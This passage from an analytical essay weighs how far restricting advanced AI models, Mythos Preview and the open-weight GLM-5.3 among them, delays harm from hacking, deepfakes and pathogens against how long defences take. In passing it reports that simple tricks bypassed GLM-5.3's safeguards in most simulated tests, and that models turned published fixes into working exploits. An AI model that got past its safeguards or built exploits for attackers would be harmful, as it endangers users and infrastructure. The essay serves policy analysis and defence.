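The number of reported flaws is not a good measure of harm either, because it rises when defenders search harder and many reports turn out to be wrong. The PHP security team has published 15 flaws since 1 July and dealt with more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

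### Break-ins with signs of AI

The best-described intrusion began with a search for firewalls, which are meant to keep attackers out of a network. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports findings by the Israeli security company Dream, which suspects a group linked to China. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls with exposed controls, narrowed the list to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and took full control of 25 servers. Three belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where the attackers also stole login details.

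They had written their own version of the PHP2Shell attack for one company's firewalls and combined it with a known flaw in Linux. The firewalls used PHP 8.0.30, which is too old to receive PHP's official fix. Such outdated versions are common. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) cites a count of about 1.5 million servers that disclosed their PHP version, 59% of which used a version that PHP no longer repairs.

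Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attackers' machines, along with an AI hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. This is reasonable evidence that the group used AI, but it doesn't show which model did what, or whether the attack would have failed without AI. DeepSeek and Kimi models are available as open weights, but the attackers could have used them through an online service. None of these findings suggests that the attackers used GLM-5.3.

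The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports another intrusion, in which attackers obtained password hashes and two-step login secrets from a European government body. There were signs that an AI agent was involved. The report also describes suspected North Korean scanning for vulnerable systems.

| Event | Who found the flaw | AI model | Attacker |
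|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox experiment | Mozilla had already fixed the first flaw; the experiment exposed another | Open (GLM-5.3) | Researchers |
| PHP2Shell disclosure | A PHP developer in 2024, then Calif, OpenAI and Wiz | Closed | None |
| Attempt recorded by Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 25 servers | Others had found both flaws; the group wrote its own exploit | Open and closed models both present, roles unclear | Suspected China-linked group |
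| European government body | Others had found PHP2Shell | Signs of an agent, model unclear | Unclear |
| GitLab flaw and the Alpine attempt | joaxcar | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the experiment clearly depended on an open-weight model, and it harmed nobody. No attacker in these cases is known to be an amateur. The group behind the 25 servers were almost certainly not amateurs, since they developed their exploit in a laboratory before using it and knew what to do once inside a network.

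### Would an open Mythos in April have been fine?

Lambert returned to this question on 30 October, after PHP2Shell. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had conceded that an open-weight Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares about open models, because the danger to computer systems was real and immediate. Lambert now regretted not defining "fine". The revised argument is that the software industry faces an expensive, forced change in how it works, and that some AI safety researchers deserve credit for expecting a period of instability.

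Lambert still distinguishes between outages of public infrastructure and technology companies having to work much harder to protect their users. The Wall Street Journal had reported that emergency response teams were under strain, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. A more worrying case was the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which paused withdrawals on 29 October because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. But cryptocurrency companies have a long history of thefts, so the case is a poor guide to whether AI is causing new harm.

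The strongest objection to Lambert's original claim is that a fairly quiet September does not show that April would have been quiet, because defenders had used the time in between. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April, attackers could have started looking for those flaws the same day. GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months later.

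PHP2Shell partly supports this objection. The main flaw behind it already existed in April, and a capable attacker might have worked out how to use it. However, the PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in the year, yet it credits reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with showing how serious the problem was, so attackers using Mythos might have missed it too.

Fasano and colleagues also argue that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious users can do. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells a competing closed model, but Epoch AI's researchers did not run into any safeguards. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that Anthropic's tests put the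 model close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, which agrees with the benchmark scores.

Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use GLM-5.3 as well. Lambert puts more weight on this, arguing that open models help balance attack and defence. Ament and colleagues take no position on that balance. The events of October can't settle the question, because the important discoveries known to have involved AI were made with closed models.

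Lambert is right that GLM-5.3's release has not so far led to the disaster some people feared. The claim about April is much weaker, because it depends on what would have happened without the head start that defenders had.

### The warning of 1 December

Government agencies have become more worried during the year. Uren reported that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the latest warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on 1 December. It says that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

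Lambert expected an acceleration in the risk to society, not a step change. The NCSC's title seems to contradict this, but it refers to what AI can do. Both could be right if capability has jumped and the harm has not yet followed.

On the same day, AISI published a result that helps explain the concern. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168 and took about 15 hours, while GPT-6 Astra typically cost $429 and took about 43 hours.

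The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no person or AI was responding to the intrusion, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

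Both successful models are closed, so an amateur's main obstacle would be their safeguards, not the price. If open-weight models take their usual four to seven months to catch up, counting from 1 December, they would reach this level between April and July 2027. They would reach it somewhat earlier if the lag is counted from the models' release, and later if these models are an unusually large jump in capability.

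### Which lag the autumn measured

Autumn 2026 provides a good measurement of one affordability lag, for turning a published security fix into a working browser exploit with little human help. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, could do this, and so could GLM-5.3, whose weights became public about 143 days later. Epoch AI's result shows an open-weight model doing this particular job for about $1,000, so the estimate depends less on whether the two models are equal overall. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic counted exploits that ran an attacker's code and Epoch AI counted pages that stole a file. The lag would also be longer for someone who could not afford the failed attempts.

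The uptake lag had lasted 99 days by 5 December and was still running, which is too short a time to tell a slow spread from a fast one. At the yearly rate of 0.10 estimated from the earlier cases, the chance of wide harmful use within 99 days is about 3%. The three harms that did spread had a yearly rate of 0.75, counted from the appearance of a packaged tool, and even at that rate the chance is only 18%. Wide use by amateurs was therefore unlikely by now, even if GLM-5.3 eventually proves as harmful as the pessimists expect.

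## Comparing the time bought with the time defences need

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview held for about 143 days if GLM-5.3 matched the model, and for six or seven months if it did not. Whether that was long enough depends on how much work defenders had to do.

### The test

Four lengths of time matter:

- The warning, *W*, runs from the day defenders learn that a capability is coming to the day its developer first releases it to anyone.
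- The delay, *D*, runs from that release until amateurs can get the capability.
- The uptake lag, *U*, runs from then until harmful use is widespread.
- The defence time, *R*, is the time needed to put an effective defence in place.

The delay is long enough if:

*W* + *D* + *U* > *R*

This assumes that defenders start work on the first day of the warning. Every month they wait adds a month to *R*. Counting *U* makes sense for scams or deepfakes, where a few early cases do limited damage, but a cautious planner should set it to zero if the first attack could kill thousands of people.

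The warning and the delay together make up the preparation time, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but most attackers cannot do it yet. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen it. One is to delay wide access for a limited time, as companies already do when they keep their newest models closed. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, which increases *W* without restricting anyone. For example, trials can measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon.

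*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a framework for deciding how to use the time. Compute thresholds and staged release affect which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation takes those capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the harm that follows. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by hiding staff contact details or prosecuting offenders. Defence makes the attempt fail, which could involve training staff and letting few of them open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after the criminal gets in, for example with false documents planted beforehand among the real ones.

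Avoidance lengthens the uptake lag, while defence and remedy each have their own defence time. A harm can therefore have several values of *R*, and a planner who finds one hopelessly long should check the others.

### What early access to Mythos achieved

Firefox is the best-documented success. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that its developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of these, all fixed in a single release. Outside researchers reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other AI models and older methods. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them.

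The work took more than 100 programmers and had started in February with Opus 4.6, a weaker model that anyone could use. By the time Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla had already built software to direct the search, test each finding and pass the real ones to engineers, so it only had to swap in the new model. An organisation that started from nothing in April would have needed longer.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win outright. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that took months of expert work to find, because they needed only one. The number of flaws is finite, so defenders can find them all if AI makes each one easy to find. Mozilla says an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model did. But it warns that AI-written code may become too complex for people to understand, which would keep adding flaws. The April fixes also did not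 remove every exploitable flaw, since GLM-5.3 still broke into all six Firefox versions that Epoch AI tested in the autumn.

Other partners found far more flaws in total. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true number is several times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. However, the test depends on how many flaws partners fixed, and this figure includes all the verified flaws they reported finding.

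Only the open-source part of the work is open to outside checking. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
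| Patched | 629 |

According to the dashboard, human checking is the bottleneck. Of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 had no outside check, so only 1,862 of the findings that outside firms had reviewed had reached maintainers.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) calls the results a failure. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. That figure comes from Anthropic's list of individual findings, which is much less complete than the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the dashboard's count at 421 in September, so by that measure maintainers had patched another 208 in about eight weeks. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the two sets of figures and found only part of the criticism justified. Neither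 count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Reviewing bad reports takes time that maintainers could spend fixing other problems.

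VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that few of the flaws were useful to attackers or, equally, that defenders fixed them in time.

The dashboard figures allow a rough estimate of the defence time. Maintainers had not patched 4,458 of the reported flaws by 2 November. At 208 patches every eight weeks, clearing that backlog would take more than three years. Rejecting bad reports would shorten the list, but new findings are still arriving. The average Anthropic gave in May, two weeks to patch a serious flaw, is much shorter because it covers only completed fixes and so leaves out the slow ones. Maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws by then, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

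Companies can move much faster on their own code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic began selling a scanning product to businesses, customers patched over 2,100 flaws. Much open-source software depends on volunteers, so money for maintainers may save more time than a better model.

### From a fix to a protected user

A fix protects only those who have installed it, and publishing it helps attackers find the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, timed how quickly Anthropic's models could use published fixes to write exploits. For the Firefox fixes they studied, the update came out a median of 19 days after the code was published. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and all eight of its exploits in about 12 hours.

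The model did almost as well against Windows, although Microsoft does not publish the source code. It built eight exploits from 21 fixes, at an average cost of about $2,000, that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. By contrast, the WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the fix.

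These tests make attacks look somewhat easier than they are. Anthropic switched off the safeguards. The Firefox exploits also worked against just one component, so an attacker would need another flaw to get past the browser's remaining protections. But Epoch AI's later experiment with GLM-5.3 used the whole browser, and the fastest case still took only 12 hours.

Staged release gives defenders one opportunity to fix old flaws before attackers have the same model, but it doesn't help with flaws fixed later. Attackers need hours or days to exploit a flaw once its fix is released, while users take one to three weeks to install the fix. Defenders can close that gap only by getting updates to users faster. Mozilla has moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly, which helps but still leaves attackers several days.

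Some systems take far longer to patch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that power and water systems can go without patches for years or even decades. Operators may be unable to interrupt the service, the company that wrote the software may have closed, or other equipment may need the old version. According to jyn.dev, finding flaws is easy compared with installing fixes. The firewalls that attackers broke into during "Black October" were running a version of PHP too old to receive the official fix, and the retirement of SHA-1 will have taken 25 years.

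### Laws against deepfakes and barriers to pathogens

The United States took seven and a half years from the first face-swapped videos to make publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime, and websites' duty to remove them began a year later. Much of the delay came from Congress not acting, since California passed a narrower law after about two years. A legislature that started at once could probably finish in two or three years. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, prosecution counts as avoidance and removal as remedy.

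For pathogens, the most developed form of avoidance is DNA-synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many do this voluntarily, and the US government first published guidance in 2010. Rules issued in 2024 under an order from President Biden required federally funded researchers, but not other customers, to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. Fifteen years after the first guidance, a private buyer in the United States could still legally order DNA from a company that did not screen.

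The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but that vaccine works only against smallpox and closely related viruses. The country was much less prepared for an unfamiliar disease. In early 2020 the national stockpile had about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year. Regulators first approved a Covid-19 vaccine just under 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited much longer for a dose.

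### Working the test

The table applies the test to the three harms. Hacking has three rows because its defence times differ so much, and deepfakes have two because the warnings differ just as much.

| Harm | Warning | Delay | Uptake lag | Total time | Defence time | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: software that updates itself | 0–2 months | 5–7 months | Up to 2 years | 8 months–2¾ years | About 3 months for the first round of fixes | Yes, for many old flaws |
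| Hacking: open-source software | 0–2 months | 5–7 months | Up to 2 years | 8 months–2¾ years | Over 3 years at the autumn rate | Probably not |
| Hacking: infrastructure | 0–2 months | 5–7 months | Up to 2 years | 8 months–2¾ years | Years to decades | No |
| Sexual deepfakes: face-swapped video | None | Under 2 years | Under 2 years | About 3¼ years | 7½–8½ years | No |
| Sexual deepfakes: generated images | 4½ years | 4 months | 1–2 years | 6–7 years | 7½–8½ years | No |
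| Pathogens | Up to 16 months, including the delay | Included in the warning | Counted as zero | Up to 16 months | Over 15 years for compulsory screening | No |

For hacking, the lower total is the time from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April to 5 December, because amateurs had not caused widespread harm by then. The upper total uses the longest time any completed case took to spread after a packaged tool existed. This upper total could be too low if hacking resembles the harms that never spread. Mozilla's warning was the longest, at two months.

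The total for generated images is longer only because there was more warning. Nobody had much notice of face-swapped videos, but anyone who watched them spread knew what people would do with an image generator four and a half years before DALL-E 2. The federal law still came too late.

The pathogen row is the least certain. Toner judged in 2025 that the preparation time for this threat had already begun, because OpenAI had said that February that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known pathogens. By June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the leading closed models on biology tasks, according to SaferAI's tests, and it refused none of them. By these dates, the preparation time was 16 months at most. But good results on such tasks do not prove that a novice could make a pathogen, and laboratory skill remains a serious obstacle. The real time available may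 therefore be much longer, though it would have to be more than ten times longer to match the record on screening.

### Nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the strongest case for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. They would let most AI spread freely and restrict a technology only if it helps attackers more than defenders and could cause catastrophic rather than local harm. By this rule, help with pathogens should stay restricted, whereas the case for restricting image generators is debatable.

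The main reason Hendrycks and colleagues give is that attackers have a lasting advantage in biology and infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and someone attacking a power grid needs only one flaw that its operators have missed. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, and checking the identity of users, such as virologists, who need a model's dangerous abilities for their work. They also want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. They accept that this is "not a permanent solution" but say it would give governments time to strengthen society's defences.

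The usual objection concerns enforcement. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work because a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which few can obtain, and that AI has no comparable ingredient. Chip controls provide a period of advantage, and their value depends on how a government uses it. Toner also objects to the surveillance that lasting controls would require.

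Recent measurements support the critics on ordinary national controls, since they put the best open-weight models only about three to ten months behind closed ones. But if an agreement that included China led every leading developer to withhold its weights, amateurs would have to wait until they could train such a model themselves. With a budget of $10,000, they would wait between two and eight years to train a model that costs $100 million today. A richer group would probably break the agreement sooner, but the agreement could still make the delay several times longer. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals might agree because neither side gains from armed terrorists, and they point to past American cooperation with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

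### A short delay plus resilience

Toner would accept a delay of a year or two and use it to strengthen defences. For cybersecurity, Toner's examples include helping infrastructure operators rework their security and building the newest models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents. For biology, they include screening, vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and stocks of protective equipment. Toner does not estimate how long each would take.

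This policy suits software that updates itself. A delay of five to seven months was longer than Mozilla needed for its first round of fixes. The policy is less convincing for defences that take many years. Toner acknowledges that the time may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive together or a new technique suddenly makes published models better at hacking. Z.ai came close to the second case when it more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score in two months without training a new base model.

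The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore about how hard to work at extending the delay. Both sides want a delay, and both want governments to use it to build resilience. How much effort to put into extending it should depend on the harm. Extra months are very valuable when defenders can complete their defences in that time or when a single attack could be catastrophic.

### Open weights and the risk they add

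In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for measuring marginal risk instead. This is the danger an open-weight model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools, after allowing for existing defences. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. Measuring marginal risk prevents the common error of blaming an open model for something any determined person could already do.

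Open weights clearly made a difference for sexual images in August 2022, because Stable Diffusion offered something that no restricted service did. For scam emails, they added little to what ChatGPT already offered. They have come to make more of a difference for hacking as closed models have acquired stronger safeguards, since an open-weight model of similar ability now gives attackers help that the closed one refuses.

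Under this measure, a regulator could approve a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total risk grew greatly. To detect the accumulated change, the regulator would also have to compare each model with a baseline from a fixed date before release.

Supporters of open weights also value them for defence. Axios reports that when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects with its models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The patching times suggest that Delangue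 is right about companies that can update their software quickly, but not about hospitals.

Trusted-access schemes weaken the argument that defenders need open weights. On one set of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with the lowest level of approval, and none for users approved to test security by simulating attacks. A company with that last kind of approval would not have had Hugging Face's problem, but companies have to apply before an emergency, and small organisations may not qualify.

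Once a model's weights are public, this debate has little bearing on what to do about that model. Lawfare reads the Five Eyes agencies' June warning as an admission that nobody can restrict AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users any longer. jyn.dev expects a ban on hosting GLM-5.3-flash in the United States or Europe to fail because copies would move to file-sharing sites. It also warns that banning access to the best closed models would deprive defenders of their strongest tool.

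For sexual deepfakes, marginal risk is the most useful of the three approaches. Capable image models have been public since 2022, so withholding another gains little time unless that model would make abuse much easier. Quickly removing the images and prosecuting offenders will probably achieve more. For hacking, the figures support Toner's policy, with as much help as possible for the defenders who are slowest to patch. For pathogens, they support withholding the weights, because the harm could be catastrophic and existing defences are incomplete.

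### When defence takes longer than any delay

If *R* is larger than *D* + *U*, defenders must start at least *R* − *D* − *U* before the release. Clearing the open-source backlog at the autumn rate would take about 40 months. If attackers caused widespread harm eight months after a release, maintainers would have to start 32 months before it. No developer can give that much notice of a particular model, so maintainers have to start work based on the general trend.

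A second option is to choose a defence that takes less time. An operator that cannot patch its control systems for ten years may be able to disconnect them from the internet in weeks. jyn.dev recommends dividing networks so that one break-in does not expose everything, testing backups, and practising a restart from nothing. These measures limit the damage from an attack but don't prevent it. The drawback of disconnection is that engineers then have to install each update in person.

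Defenders can also remove whole classes of flaw. Mozilla changed Firefox's design after researchers repeatedly used the same method to escape one of its protections, and Mythos Preview's later attempts to use that method all failed. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. Rewriting old software is slow, but new software can be written in these languages from the start with little extra effort.

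For pathogens, it makes sense to control an ingredient that is harder to copy than a model. AI Frontiers objects to nuclear-style controls on the grounds that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, but making a virus from its published sequence normally requires synthetic DNA, which a limited number of companies sell. Requiring them all to screen orders would hinder an attacker whichever model the attacker used. Many companies already screen, so governments have gone 15 years without such a rule more from a lack of political will than because it is technically difficult. The time this defence needs could therefore shrink quickly. Until screening is compulsory, developers can keep the relevant knowledge out of the training data of any model whose weights they intend to publish.
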